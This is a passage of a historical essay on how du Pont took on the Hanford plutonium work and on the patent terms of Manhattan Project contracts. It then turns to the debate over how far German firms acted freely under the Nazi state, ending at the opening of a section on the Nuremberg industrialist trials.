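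The team reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles," according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a statement of the project's history and risks drawn up for the government, du Pont and the university to sign. Du Pont then suggested that the government compare plutonium with the two rival processes before committing itself. OSRD and the Army set up a committee of five, three of them from du Pont. The committee reported after six days of study, and the government again asked du Pont to build the plant. The company repeated that it was reluctant, the government insisted, and du Pont signed a preliminary contract on December 21.

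Du Pont was a chemical company with no experience of nuclear physics, and it had good reason to be nervous. But as far as the company or the government knew, no other industrial firm in the country had such experience either, so the Army had no reason to look elsewhere on that account. Du Pont's engineers would normally have built a series of larger and larger trial plants, but here they had to design the trial plant and the full-sized one at the same time. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes du Pont's president, Walter Carpenter, calling the job "about equivalent to perpetual motion."

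The work was also dangerous. If the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, water in the middle of the pile would begin to boil within three seconds. The pile could then explode, or its uranium could burn and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding country. A much smaller failure could also end the venture. Each pile would have about 1,500 tubes of uranium. If as few as 15 failed in the worst places, the pile might stop working, and radiation could keep repair crews away for months.

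Carpenter also worried that people might revive the "merchants of death" charge from the Nye Committee's day, which he thought baseless.

Groves appealed to patriotism, telling the company that the project was essential to the country's defense and could affect the outcome of the war. In the memorandum's fuller account of the argument, the highest officials believed that enough plutonium could end the war by itself, that the enemy was very probably trying to make it, and that the only defense was to have it as well. Sources differ on how far Roosevelt was personally involved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) credits a telephone call from him to du Pont's president. Carpenter, who would have taken the call, is the better witness, and he remembered only that Groves insisted Roosevelt and his advisers wanted to go ahead.

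The memorandum is strong evidence of what du Pont wanted on record, but not necessarily of what its directors felt. The company was about to sign the final contract, and a document full of warnings would protect it if the plant failed or exploded. But its reluctance does not look like a bargaining tactic, because du Pont did not use it to ask for money.

### The one-dollar contract

Carpenter told Groves that du Pont wanted no fee, profit or patent rights. In recollections reprinted as Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, Groves explains that the contract provided for a fee of one dollar for purely legal reasons. The government paid all the costs of the plant, about $350 million, including the salaries of the du Pont staff who worked on it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that du Pont did not receive the dollar until 1950 because the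 contract had taken so long to terminate.

A fee of 1 percent would have come to $3.5 million. At Lincoln Electric's tax rate of about 82 percent, du Pont's shareholders would have kept about $630,000 of it. Giving up the fee therefore meant a modest loss for them, and it allowed the company to tell a future Senate committee that it had made no profit.

Du Pont was much more careful about losses. It promised to use its best judgment but did not promise that the plant would work, and it would not accept responsibility for the results or for what its employees did in the course of the work. The government took on that responsibility and agreed to hold the company harmless for injuries and damage. At du Pont's request, Bush sent Roosevelt a letter explaining why the United States was assuming these risks. Roosevelt initialed it, and du Pont received a photostat.

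Du Pont's directors could have defended the 1942 contract on the same ground as their predecessors' refusal in 1917, their duty to shareholders. Once they had decided they could not refuse, a job with no profit and no liability was a cautious choice, because a large profit might have brought another investigation and one accident could have ruined the company. Crawford Greenewalt, the du Pont engineer who worked most closely with the Chicago scientists, said instead that after the assurance from the president it became "a question of patriotic duty." He may well be right about the motive, though patriotism does not explain why du Pont wanted the photostat.

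Besides the fee and the patents, du Pont gave up the time of many good engineers during the war and, according to *DuPont Joins the Team*, vowed to leave the bomb business afterward. It demanded full charge of the plutonium project at Oak Ridge, and Groves and Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, gladly agreed. Du Pont also gained staff who knew how to build a reactor. It would have had trouble using that knowledge commercially, but having it made du Pont the obvious company to ask the next time.

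### Who decided technical matters

Some of the Chicago scientists thought they did not need du Pont. In October 1942 several told Groves that with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen they could quickly design and build the plutonium plant themselves, then hand it to a company or to civil servants to run. In the recollections on Isegoria, Groves calls this absurd, because construction at Hanford later employed 45,000 people at its peak and strained even du Pont. The scientists could not have known those figures in 1942. Still, Greenewalt also thought they had no idea what building such a plant involved, and the size of the work force supports him.

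On paper, du Pont recommended the processes and equipment, the University of Chicago concurred, and the government accepted them, so neither the company nor the scientists had the last word. The university also had to agree to every major technical decision before du Pont acted on it. This gave the university something close to a veto, although, like du Pont, it did not have to guarantee that the process would work.

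The original plan was to build four piles at Hanford. Allowing for ordinary stoppages and losses, four piles would yield an estimated 600 grams of plutonium a day, and three would yield 450. The Army told du Pont that it needed plutonium in lots of about 15 to 18 kilograms, without explaining how a bomb would use them.

| Piles | Estimated output per day | Time to make one lot of 15 to 18 kilograms |
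|---|---|---|
| Three | 450 grams | 33 to 40 days |
| Four | 600 grams | 25 to 30 days |

Du Pont drew up a tentative schedule showing when various numbers of lots of plutonium would be ready with one, two, three or four piles. Only the Army knew what the plutonium was worth to it, and its contracting officer decided on three piles. But the officer relied on du Pont's schedule, and du Pont itself considered the figures very rough.

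Responsibility for the number of fuel channels in each pile is harder to assign. In September 1943 the plan was for about 1,500, but the first pile, the B Reactor, had 2,004. The memorandum had warned that radioactive by-products might "poison" a pile by absorbing neutrons, and that the pile would need excess reactivity, a reserve that could keep the chain reaction going despite such losses. When the B Reactor started up, its operators found that one by-product, xenon, was indeed poisoning it. The extra channels left room for more uranium and therefore more reactivity. Neither the memorandum nor the museum's account of the reactor credits anyone with adding them, so the case is good evidence of cautious engineering but does little to show who was in charge.

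The hardest problem at K-25 was the barrier, a thin metal sheet with billions of microscopic holes in every square inch. When uranium gas passes through it, the lighter atoms get through slightly more often, and after thousands of repetitions the gas is rich in uranium-235. In 1943 Groves ordered a factory in Decatur, Illinois, to mass-produce a nickel barrier developed at Columbia. That November, with production under way, Kellex came up with a better barrier. Kellex asked Groves to strip the Decatur plant and refit it for this one, and he agreed.

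Groves had the final decision and could have refused, but he was choosing between designs that his contractors had given him. He had already let construction of K-25 begin without a suitable barrier, and the plant was one-third complete before Kellex had one. Having taken that risk, he had good reason to listen when the designers changed their minds.

The Army supervised daily operations more closely than an ordinary customer would. At Hanford, du Pont ran the railroad, the buses, the safety program and the town of Richland, where the operating staff lived, all under the control of an Army area engineer on the site (Manhattan District, 1946). Du Pont had managerial control in the sense that its people gave the orders on the shop floor, but the government owned the plant and decided what it made.

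### The patent program

In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt directed the government to control as much of the project as possible through patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, explains that the patent program was partly meant to keep scientists and contractors from using their inventions to influence atomic policy. Leo Szilard, who invented the reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his invention this way. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave the project, and Szilard signed.

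By the end of 1946 the Manhattan District's patent lawyers had docketed 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for secret applications. They had filed somewhat fewer than 1,800 of those applications, mostly in the United States but also in Britain and Canada. They oversaw 2,424 contracts and subcontracts, and before clearing a contract they examined the laboratory notebooks for unreported inventions. If they were unsure whether a minor invention was worth a patent, they applied for one.

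The patent program even covered the bomb. Its head, Captain Robert Lavender, told puzzled senators that many outsiders would file their own patent applications once the bomb had gone off, and that the government should file before them. Newman and Miller mock him in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, remarking that anyone who built a private atomic bomb would be open to a civil suit. Lavender's point was sounder than they allow, though more so for reactors and chemical processes, which had peacetime uses, than for bombs.

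The government demanded more rights to inventions from some contractors than from others. OSRD's older contracts had often let a company keep its inventions and give the government a license to use them for defense. After Roosevelt's directive, the lawyers renegotiated these contracts, and the Manhattan District settled on patent clauses that varied with the work.

| Kind of contract | What the company could keep |
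|---|---|
| Supplying standard goods, or goods to the Army's specifications | Its patent rights; it did not have to assign any to the government |
| Production with some development | At least the sole license for uses outside the project's field |
| Production with research | At least a license for such uses, which others could also hold |
| Research | Nothing as of right |
| Du Pont at Hanford | Nothing, at du Pont's own insistence |

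Suppose a pump maker adapted one of its products for K-25. Under the clause for production and development, the government would take title to the invention and could use it anywhere, but the company would have the sole right to license it to, say, oil refineries. The logic was that the company had brought its own skill to the job and the government needed control only over atomic energy.

Du Pont's refusal of patents at Hanford was unusual, and its other contracts with the project had the standard patent clauses. At Hanford, the company also refused to report inventions or do any of the usual legal work. Before its employees signed a patent application, it wanted a formal statement from the University of Chicago that the invention was theirs and not the university's. This demand fits a company determined to give nobody grounds for saying it had taken something.

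Unlike du Pont, General Electric sought to keep commercial rights. In three early contracts, it insisted on keeping title to inventions that were not important to the project, while giving the government a license to use them. For the important inventions, it insisted on a license to use them in other fields, which it could pass on to other firms. It later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts but kept its own version for some production work. The Manhattan District's list of exceptions does not mention Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide or Kellex, which suggests that they worked on the standard terms. If so, the companies that built and ran the uranium plants could expect to keep some commercial rights, and du Pont's willingness to give up such rights is a poor guide to what the government usually had to offer.

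Patents gave the government the least control where work had started before its contracts. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California had done most of the basic chemistry of plutonium before it signed with OSRD, so the government did not automatically own the results. The inventors, the university and Bush all wanted the patents. The argument lasted a decade, and in 1955 each inventor received $100,000.

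### Influence outside the contracts

A contract records the agreed terms but seldom shows who proposed them, or how often an officer simply took a contractor's advice. In late 1942, three of the five people who compared the ways of making bomb material were du Pont employees, while du Pont was deciding whether to accept the plutonium job. We know this because du Pont wanted its reluctance on record. Most contractors had no reason to include such a history in their agreements.

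Much of the project's business could be settled in conversation, without a written record. A Union Carbide subsidiary that bought uranium ore shared the eighteenth floor of Carbide's New York headquarters with the Army office that coordinated uranium supplies, so its staff could walk down the hall to ask what the Army wanted. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works began purifying uranium after Compton and two colleagues visited its head, Edward Mallinckrodt Jr., an old friend of Compton's. These arrangements saved time. They would also have made it easy for a company to influence a request before receiving it, and the resulting contract would not show whether this had happened.

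In one case, General Electric's influence is visible in other firms' contracts. Some of the Army's area engineers included its patent clause because they thought it had become standard, though nobody had decided to adopt it. The patent lawyers found out later and had to renegotiate the contracts, except where the work had produced no inventions.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and du Pont's return

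Congress put atomic energy under public ownership in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan District in January 1947. The commission became the sole producer of fissionable material, the uranium-235 and plutonium used in bombs. Companies needed a license to make equipment for producing it, and only the government could use an atomic weapon.

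The Act also did by statute what Lavender's office had tried to do one application at a time. It banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones, with compensation. For inventions with several uses, it revoked only part of the owner's rights. A company with a patent on a vacuum pump, for example, would keep its rights in ordinary industry, but the commission could license a competitor to make the same pump for the uranium plants.

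Newman and Miller call these rules radical but argue convincingly that most inventors lost little under them. An inventor could not legally have sold a plutonium device to anyone except the government anyway, and he would still receive compensation. Newman had worked on the law he was defending, as counsel to the Senate committee that handled the bill. The House was harder to persuade, and at one point it replaced the patent section with one that did not mention secrecy.

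Private companies still ran the plants after these changes. General Electric took over Hanford from du Pont on September 1, 1946, a month after Truman signed the Act. The commission continued to hire contractors to manage its plants and laboratories, partly on the Manhattan District's model, and the Act required it to promote private enterprise and competition. The practice has lasted, and the Department of Energy's *Contract #DE-NA0001942* (2024) is for the management and operation of Y-12, where Tennessee Eastman worked during the war.

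Du Pont had kept its promise to leave, but in 1950 the commission asked it to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, told its 122,000 stockholders that du Pont had not wanted the job and had accepted only after "assurances from highest governmental sources" that it was vital. Du Pont still feared the "merchant of death" label, Time reported, and it now also resented three antitrust suits in which the government sought to break the company up.

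Arthur Krock of the New York Times complained that the government was trying to make du Pont bigger and smaller at the same time. The complaint was partly fair, but a government can reasonably want a company's engineers without wanting it to dominate its markets. Neither side's position had changed much since 1942. The government still had no organization of its own that it preferred to du Pont's, and du Pont still did not think it could refuse. It signed on the Hanford terms, under which the government paid all costs and du Pont gave up all patents and received a fee of one dollar.

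## Company and ministry archives: German industry under the Nazi state

Du Pont's directors thought in 1942 that they could not refuse the government, but nobody had threatened to arrest them or take their factories. German directors had reason to fear both. Historians who have studied company archives and ministry files disagree about how much this fear affected what German companies did.

The economic historians Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms still had "ample scope" to decide what to make and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing. Even when the state wanted a plant for war purposes, it usually let a company choose among several kinds of contract. One reason, in their view, was that officials believed private owners ran factories more efficiently. The essays that Buchheim collected in *German Industry in the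 Nazi Period* also find that companies kept a high degree of autonomy.

Hayes, who has written histories of the chemical companies IG Farben and Degussa, calls these claims half-truths. He argues that executives weighed each offer under threat. He also argues that Buchheim and Scherner looked at projects the state wanted but neglected those that companies wanted and the state blocked.

### Contracts for unprofitable plants

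The Nazi government wanted Germany to produce its own fuel, rubber and metals, often at well above world prices. A company that built such a plant could lose its investment as soon as cheap imports returned, much as American aircraft companies feared losing theirs when military orders stopped. The German state took on this risk in three main ways:

1. *Lease.* The state owned the plant and a private company leased it, as under the American Defense Plant Corporation, though Germany adopted the arrangement several years earlier. The German army owned many explosives plants in this way through a holding company called Montan.
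2. *Guarantee.* The company built and owned the plant, and the state guaranteed a price high enough to cover its costs and a fixed return. In exchange, the state usually limited the company's profit.
3. *Shared risk.* The company built and owned the plant with the help of a cheap loan, a subsidy or a faster tax write-off. It kept more of any profit but also bore more of any loss.

A company would want a lease or a guarantee for a plant it expected to be useless in peacetime, but might accept less help if it expected a lasting market and wanted to keep more of the profit. The contracts are therefore good evidence of what managers expected, and their varied terms suggest real bargaining.

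In 1927, IG Farben began making gasoline at its Leuna works by treating brown coal with hydrogen under high pressure. Many people expected oil to run short at the time, but the price of oil then collapsed and the plant lost money. In December 1933, the company signed a contract with the government, agreeing to raise output to about 350,000 tons a year. In return, the government guaranteed it a price for ten years that covered its costs, depreciation and a 5 percent return on the capital invested. Any profit above 5 percent went to the government.

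Suppose the guaranteed price was 20 pfennigs a liter. If gasoline sold for 15, the government owed the company 5 pfennigs on each liter, and if it sold for 25, the company owed the government 5. IG Farben could no longer lose money on the plant or make a large profit from it.

IG Farben and the government both entered this contract voluntarily. The company wanted to rescue a bad investment, and the government wanted fuel from a process the company controlled. The contract fits Buchheim and Scherner's account well, but it dates from the regime's first year, before Göring's Four Year Plan and most of the episodes that Hayes thinks frightened other companies.

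### Junkers, Brabag and the Hermann Göring Works

Hayes's main examples of force are few, but every large company knew about them.

| Year | Business | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Junkers, an aircraft maker | Forced its owner to sell |
| 1934 | Brabag, a new company making fuel from brown coal | Schacht, the economics minister, ordered unwilling private companies to fund it |
| 1937 | Iron ore fields at Salzgitter | Took them from the steel companies for the new Hermann Göring Works |
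| 1941 | Kontinentale Öl, set up to exploit oil in conquered Eastern Europe | Kept control of it while private companies supplied part of the capital |

The economist Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, dates the state's takeover of Hugo Junkers's company to 1934. He writes that Junkers had refused to do what the government wanted and that the state paid him for the plant. The payment made this milder than outright confiscation, but Junkers still had to give up his company.

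At Salzgitter, the steel companies resisted until Göring indicated that he would use the economic sabotage laws against their leaders. The Hermann Göring Works then grew into a group of state companies with more than half a million workers by 1941. According to Temin, Göring wanted it to increase domestic supply, keep private companies' prices down, and make his threats of nationalization more believable. When the steel company Gutehoffnungshütte refused to use low-grade German ore because it was unprofitable, he threatened to take over parts of the firm.

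Hayes sees a progression in these cases. In 1934 the state needed a decree to get the companies' money, in 1937 a threat was enough, and by 1941 the companies paid without either. The 1941 case is weaker evidence of fear because, as Hayes acknowledges, the companies also wanted a share of the business in occupied territory.

Scherner points out that the regime seldom used such methods after the Four Year Plan began. Hayes replies that it no longer needed to, and that officials kept reminding companies of the earlier cases. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that if private business did not carry out the Four Year Plan, "the state will assume full control." In January 1941 the vice president of the central bank told bankers that the right attitude to Nazi economic policy was their best protection against nationalization.

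The best evidence that executives took the threat of expropriation seriously is a memorandum of October 20, 1938, apparently by Ernst Poensgen, the chairman of United Steelworks. Göring had told Wilhelm Zangen, the head of industry's national association, that exports had to bring in another billion Reichsmarks the following year. If they did not, Göring would appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors of business. Poensgen thought that expropriation would be unavoidable if business performed unsatisfactorily, and that business had "never been in such danger as today."

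Poensgen was writing for a small circle of executives, years before any of them had to defend himself in court, so he had no obvious reason to invent his fear. The threat was also real. In 1939 the government appointed a commissioner for coal, Paul Walter, with authority over how much coal the mines produced and who received it. He was so incompetent that Paul Pleiger, the head of the Hermann Göring Works, pushed him aside two years later. Hayes thinks Walter's incompetence gave mine owners another reason to cooperate, since a bad commissioner could do a lot of damage.

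Executives usually worried less about nationalization than about losing business to a more willing competitor. In 1936 managers at the carmaker Opel reported "a veiled threat of confiscation" to its American owner, General Motors. In the fall of 1939 the American managers left Opel's board and accepted that the company would make parts for German bombers. Hayes, citing the historian Henry Turner, says they did so only to prevent a takeover by Junkers, which the state had taken over a few years before.

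### Profits and blocked projects

The state could steer investment without threatening anyone. According to Temin, it limited dividends to 6 percent and fixed the interest rate at 4.5 percent. Hayes reports that the tax rate on company profits rose from 20 percent in 1935 to 55 percent in 1942.

Temin, however, cites a 1937 economics ministry document to show that the largest firms were mostly exempt from profit taxes, which gave them some independence. If he is right, Hayes's rates overstate what the largest companies paid, at least in the early years. But a company could pay shareholders little of the profit it kept, and it needed official permission to get steel, building materials and labor. It therefore built up large reserves that it could spend most easily on projects the state approved.

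In early 1939, Degussa wanted to build a plant to make metallic sodium, one of its traditional products, and another to make hydrogen peroxide. It had the money and led the German market in both. Johannes Eckell, the official in charge of the chemical industry, refused the building permits and materials. He gave in only in March and September 1942, too late for Degussa to finish either plant before the end of the war. By then Degussa had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben, where Eckell used to work.

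Degussa also planned a large central factory to replace its scattered and outdated ones. Officials let it spend its own money but gave the project little other support, because the factory was not essential to the war. The company revived the plan in 1942 by adding more formaldehyde production for military use, but it completed only the formaldehyde plant.

Degussa had broken no contract and still owned all its property, managed it and kept much of the income, but it was not free to decide what to make. This is Hayes's strongest evidence against Buchheim and Scherner, because plants that an official had stopped a company from building would not appear in a file of signed contracts. Eckell first refused the permits in peacetime, though the war made the delays worse.

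Buchheim and Scherner point out that companies could keep making their usual products if they exported them, because the regime wanted foreign currency. Hayes agrees, but says exporting was often unattractive. The overvalued Reichsmark made German goods expensive abroad, and the export subsidies were cumbersome. During the first years of the war, the harmonica maker Hohner had to produce more and more military goods to keep making harmonicas, even in shrinking numbers.

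State orders could also divide a company. In 1938–39 both IG Farben and Degussa risked using up their reserves by building new plants. Their chairmen announced cuts, but several division heads preferred to expand with state support, and they often won. Hayes calls the result "indirect socialization," meaning that a firm stayed private while the state gained control over its mix of products. The term is too strong for a company that could still bargain over its terms, but the mechanism is plausible, because an ambitious manager with a ministry's support could resist his own chairman.

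Buchheim and Scherner published a response alongside Hayes's lecture in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)*, and Hayes added a rejoinder. The exchange did not end the dispute. In *Big Steel and World War II*, Schanetzky calls the scope of corporate freedom still controversial. He grants that companies had less and less room to maneuver during the war, especially in occupied Europe, but says recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed.

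The contracts are Buchheim and Scherner's best argument. A government that could frighten any company into building a plant at its own expense would not have needed to guarantee the company's costs and profit. Hayes can answer that fear affected whether and how fast a company built, while bargaining settled the price. On that reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The historian Kim Christian Priemel, who reviewed Hayes's latest book in 2026, was surprised that it left out Buchheim and Scherner's research, because he considered their work compatible with Hayes's findings.

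Hayes concedes that their account may fit relatively small firms, which the state had less reason to threaten. It also fits 1933 better than 1942, when official control over materials and labor was almost complete.

### Soviet planning and Nazi privatization

Temin goes further than Hayes, arguing that German and Soviet planning in the 1930s had much in common and that the Nazis were "socialist in practice as well as in name." Both governments fixed prices, so profits no longer showed where investment would be most useful. Both then set production targets and used terror as well as bonuses to motivate managers.

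Temin's best illustration is an allocation order that officials issued after the Deckenbach mine in the Ruhr applied in 1937 for steel to expand. The order specified the kind and quantity of steel the mine could buy and included a control number showing the steel company what priority to give it. Under the order, acquiring materials for purposes outside the Four Year Plan counted as economic sabotage. According to Temin, a manager who ignored this risked a concentration camp or death.

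An American manufacturer would have recognized the form from the Controlled Materials Plan, except for the penalty. Temin's comparison of German and Soviet output has the same problem, since any country preparing for a large war would cut consumption, whoever owned its factories. By 1937, consumption had fallen to 56 percent of output in Germany and 61 percent in the Soviet Union, while investment and government services each made up about a fifth. From 1935 to 1939, average annual munitions production, in 1944 prices, was $2.4 billion in Germany, $1.6 billion in the Soviet Union and $0.3 billion in the United States.

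Temin partly accepts this, since he also says socialist planning in the 1930s resembled military mobilization. He recognizes that private ownership mattered for long-term decisions. A Soviet manager usually moved on after about three years and had little to gain from long-term research, while a German manager could own shares and leave them to his children. That difference helps explain why German executives worried so much about market share after the war.

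The government was also selling state property, which is hard to reconcile with calling it socialist. Bel finds in *Against the mainstream* that Germany was the only Western capitalist country to systematically return state-owned firms to private ownership in the 1930s. The state had acquired most of the shares it sold during the Depression. In 1932, for example, it paid 364 percent of the market price for a large holding in the mining company at the center of United Steelworks.

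| What the state sold, 1934–1937 | Millions of Reichsmarks |
|---|---|
| Preference shares in the national railways | 224 |
| Dresdner Bank | 141 |
| United Steelworks | about 100 |
| Commerzbank | 57 |
| Deutsche Bank | 50 |
| Two shipping lines, a shipbuilder and a Silesian metals company | about 24 |

Bel puts the total proceeds from the state's sales at 595.5 million Reichsmarks, or 1.37 percent of government revenue over four years. His total includes the railway shares, but his evidence for them is a planned sale in the 1934–35 budget. Without them, the proceeds fall to about 0.9 percent of revenue. The bank sales are better documented and matter more here, because the state had owned 97 percent of Dresdner Bank and 71 percent of Commerzbank.

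Cities' income from their own companies fell from 494 million Reichsmarks in 1934 to 360 million in 1936. Bel, following an older study, also attributes this fall to the sale of local utilities. This is less convincing, because the government had begun taxing the cities' companies in 1935.

According to Bel, the government sold its holdings mainly because it needed money and wanted political support, not because it believed in private ownership. It could sell the banks and still control them tightly under a 1934 law. The sales therefore support Buchheim and Scherner on legal ownership, but they do not show that the banks' new owners could lend freely. The government also founded companies in these years, including the Hermann Göring Works.

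### IG Farben's growing dependence on the state

IG Farben did well from its gasoline contract but had less success when it tried to slow the expansion of synthetic fibers. In the mid-1930s it wanted to increase output more slowly than the regime did, because it had to consider what it could sell later. The state backed five new regional fiber companies rather than seizing IG Farben's factories. The new companies met the production targets and competed with IG Farben.

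The company could see the same thing happening in synthetic rubber, known in Germany as buna. IG Farben had developed buna through its own research and built up a monopoly on it with state help. Hayes thinks the company invested in buna because it expected a long-term profit, but would not have built as fast as the state demanded if it had not feared losing this monopoly. He gives the same explanation for its choice of Auschwitz as the site of a new rubber plant, where it used prisoners from the concentration camp.

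Fear of competitors could also be a reason to expand. In a letter of October 1940, IG Farben executives urged their chairman to join the state's plans for aluminum production in Norway. They warned that otherwise the Hermann Göring Works might take on the project and then move into magnesium too. They recalled that after the First World War the largest aluminum plant had gone to the state, leaving the company with only 20 percent of production. Hayes reads the letter as evidence of pressure, and the pressure was real. But the executives wanted the business, and a warning about the Göring Works was a good way to get their chairman's approval.

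IG Farben also had people inside the government. Many of its managers worked for Göring's Four Year Plan, as American executives did for the War Production Board. Carl Krauch, a member of IG Farben's board, directed the plan's chemical program from 1938. Eckell's treatment of Degussa suggests that having former employees in government could benefit IG Farben, though Eckell also favored other companies, and Hayes does not say that Eckell was acting for IG Farben.

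These connections did not make IG Farben's executives safe. In 1939, when the company was probably at the height of its influence, someone reported that the head of one of its three divisions had told visiting party officials that Hitler and Göring lacked the expertise to judge a technical question. The Gestapo interrogated him at length and threatened him with a trial. He had to ask the local party leader for permission to visit and apologize, according to Temin, who takes the story from Hayes.

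By 1940 IG Farben was building plants at a speed, and sometimes in places, that it would not have chosen. The government had also become an indispensable customer. Gasoline and rubber made from coal cost much more than imports, so the plants needed the state to guarantee prices or keep cheaper goods out. The 1933 contract had protected IG Farben from losses on one plant. As the company built more such plants, its future came to depend on the state continuing to support them.

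### Speer's committees

As armaments minister, Albert Speer gave company engineers more formal power over production than the War Production Board's advisory committees had. Fritz Todt had begun organizing them into committees, and Speer extended the system to most army weapons. Each main committee dealt with a type of weapon, such as tanks or ammunition, while bodies called rings dealt with parts that many weapons needed, such as ball bearings. Walter Rohland, a steel executive, ran the tank committee.

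Suppose six factories made the same shell in six ways. The committee's engineers could compare how much labor and steel each used, tell all six to adopt the best method, and move production out of the worst factory. Companies had to share designs and techniques they would normally have kept from competitors. Speer called this system the "self-responsibility" of industry. The engineers drew their authority from his ministry, but they knew far more about production than his officials did.

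Large and efficient companies had the most to gain. Their engineers sat on the committees, their methods became the standard, and they received orders for long runs of a single product. Smaller companies could lose their orders or become suppliers to larger ones. Army procurement officers lost influence because they could no longer interrupt production as easily to ask for small changes.

It is less clear that owners benefited. A company that led a committee could direct work to its own factories and learn its competitors' production methods, which would be useful after the war. But its shareholders still faced the cap on dividends, and it could not refuse the work. Power moved mostly to engineers and managers who could deliver weapons.

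Managers who failed to deliver, or whom the regime distrusted, could lose their positions. Hayes lists several chief executives the regime removed during the war, including Paul Reusch of Gutehoffnungshütte and the aircraft makers Willy Messerschmitt and Ernst Heinkel. Messerschmitt lost the management of his company in 1942, after its new Me 210 fighter proved dangerous to fly, but he continued to design aircraft. At Air Associates, the American government found it very hard to take control from a manager and still keep his skills.

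### Thyssen and the Jewish owners

The claim that the Nazi state respected private property holds only for owners the state accepted. Fritz Thyssen seemed to be one of the safest owners. He held the leading position in United Steelworks and, according to Bel, was one of only two big industrialists who supported the Nazi party before it became dominant. Soon after Hitler took power, a reorganization cut the state's stake in the company from 52 percent to less than 25 percent, too little to carry special rights.

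Thyssen opposed the war and left Germany in September 1939. The government confiscated his property because of his political disloyalty, not because he had run his steelworks badly or refused an order for steel. It also took away his citizenship, and he later spent years in German custody, partly in concentration camps. By contrast, Sewell Avery repeatedly defied Roosevelt and kept Montgomery Ward.

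Jewish owners could not protect their property by being loyal or useful. The Simson family of Suhl made weapons for the German army in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles allowed very few companies to do so. Rearmament made their factory more valuable, but in 1935 the Nazis arrested Arthur Simson and forced the family to give up the business. It became part of a foundation run by the regional party leader.

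The Nazis called the transfer of Jewish businesses to non-Jewish owners "Aryanization." Bel notes that the state increasingly drove the process after 1936–37 and that many of the largest Jewish-owned businesses survived until 1938. That November, after the Kristallnacht pogrom, the government ordered the removal of Jews from German economic life. According to Priemel, most takeovers were forced, the former owners seldom received adequate payment, and many faced extortion or plain robbery. Bel ends his study of privatization in 1937 partly to keep these transfers separate from sales of state property.

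Large private companies gained from this. They quickly dismissed their Jewish managers and employees, although Priemel notes that they considered their own interests in deciding whom to dismiss first. They could also buy competitors cheaply. The big banks financed many of the purchases, and did so more eagerly in 1937–38 because they feared that the state might create its own company to do it. Hayes says they dreaded that such a company would either succeed, which would strengthen the case for state enterprise, or hand businesses to party favorites who ran them badly, which might hurt the banks' customers.

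The bankers may have genuinely feared state competition, but unlike Simson, they had a choice, because they could have accepted making less money. Priemel, summarizing Hayes's later work, finds that executives' reasons for distancing themselves from the regime late in the war were self-interested rather than moral. The same companies later used forced labor, and many of their leaders claimed after the war that they had been compelled to act as they did.

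### What companies kept and paid for

German companies have paid for much of the research into their own past. *Recommended Reading* (Stone, 2025) reports that they came under pressure in the 1990s to open their archives, and that most did so willingly, partly because it had become good for business. Degussa commissioned Hayes's book about the company, which he titled *From Cooperation to Complicity*, so company funding does not always produce a flattering history.

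A company can still influence the record by deciding when to open its archive and which historian to ask. In the first decades after the war, companies wanted people to believe that the Nazis had coerced them, and Priemel describes their stories as half-truths, lies and tales of victimhood. But by the 1990s, a company could improve its reputation by admitting what it had done. An account of fear in a company history from the 1950s therefore deserves more suspicion than one in Poensgen's private memorandum.

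Ministry files have a different weakness. An official who drew up a contract recorded the price, the loan and the guaranteed sales, but had little reason to record that the managers feared being treated like Junkers. A frightened company and an eager one could sign the same contract, so Buchheim and Scherner's main evidence is good on the terms companies got but poor on why they accepted them. Company letters are better on motives, although executives could exaggerate a threat to win an argument with colleagues.

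Most of this research concerns large firms. Hayes's *Profits and Persecution* (2024) draws on evidence about roughly a hundred of the most important ones. Priemel says the boom in commissioned histories has largely ended, so smaller companies may never get the same attention. Businesses that Jewish owners lost are the least likely to get a company history. Many disappeared into the firms that bought them, and their surviving papers are often in the buyers' archives.

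## Trial records: German industrialists and the defense of compulsion

After the war, three American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried 41 men from IG Farben, Krupp and Friedrich Flick's steel and coal group. The defendants' main answer to the charge of using forced labor was that the Nazi state had left them no choice, and they had to persuade judges who could read their companies' files. The judges had to decide only whether a particular man could have avoided a particular crime, not how much freedom companies had in general.

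| Case | Judgment | Tried | Convicted | Convicted over forced labor | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick | December 1947 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2½ to 7 years |
| IG Farben | July 1948 | 23 | 13 | 5 | 1½ to 8 years |
| Krupp | July 1948 | 12 | 11 | 11 | nearly 3 to 12 years |

Flick received seven years, the longest sentence in his case, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*. Nine of the 27 convicted men were guilty only on other charges. Eight of them, all from IG Farben, had helped plunder property in occupied countries, and the ninth, Flick's associate Otto Steinbrinck, had belonged to the SS and supported it.

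### How companies got forced labor

The German army drafted so many workers that factories could not meet their production quotas without replacements. Germany first recruited foreign volunteers, but too few came. It then deported at least five million people from the occupied countries, according to United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences*, the ruling in the IG Farben case. Fritz Sauckel ran this program from March 1942. Companies also used prisoners of war, whom the army controlled, and concentration camp prisoners, whom the SS controlled.

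An ordinary request for workers is poor evidence that a manager wanted forced labor. He had to meet his quota, and the judges in the Flick trial found that requests to the government labor office were the only way to get workers. The office sent him whomever it had. He could not hire or dismiss anyone without its approval, and the penalties for breaking its rules included the concentration camp and death.

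### When fear excused a crime

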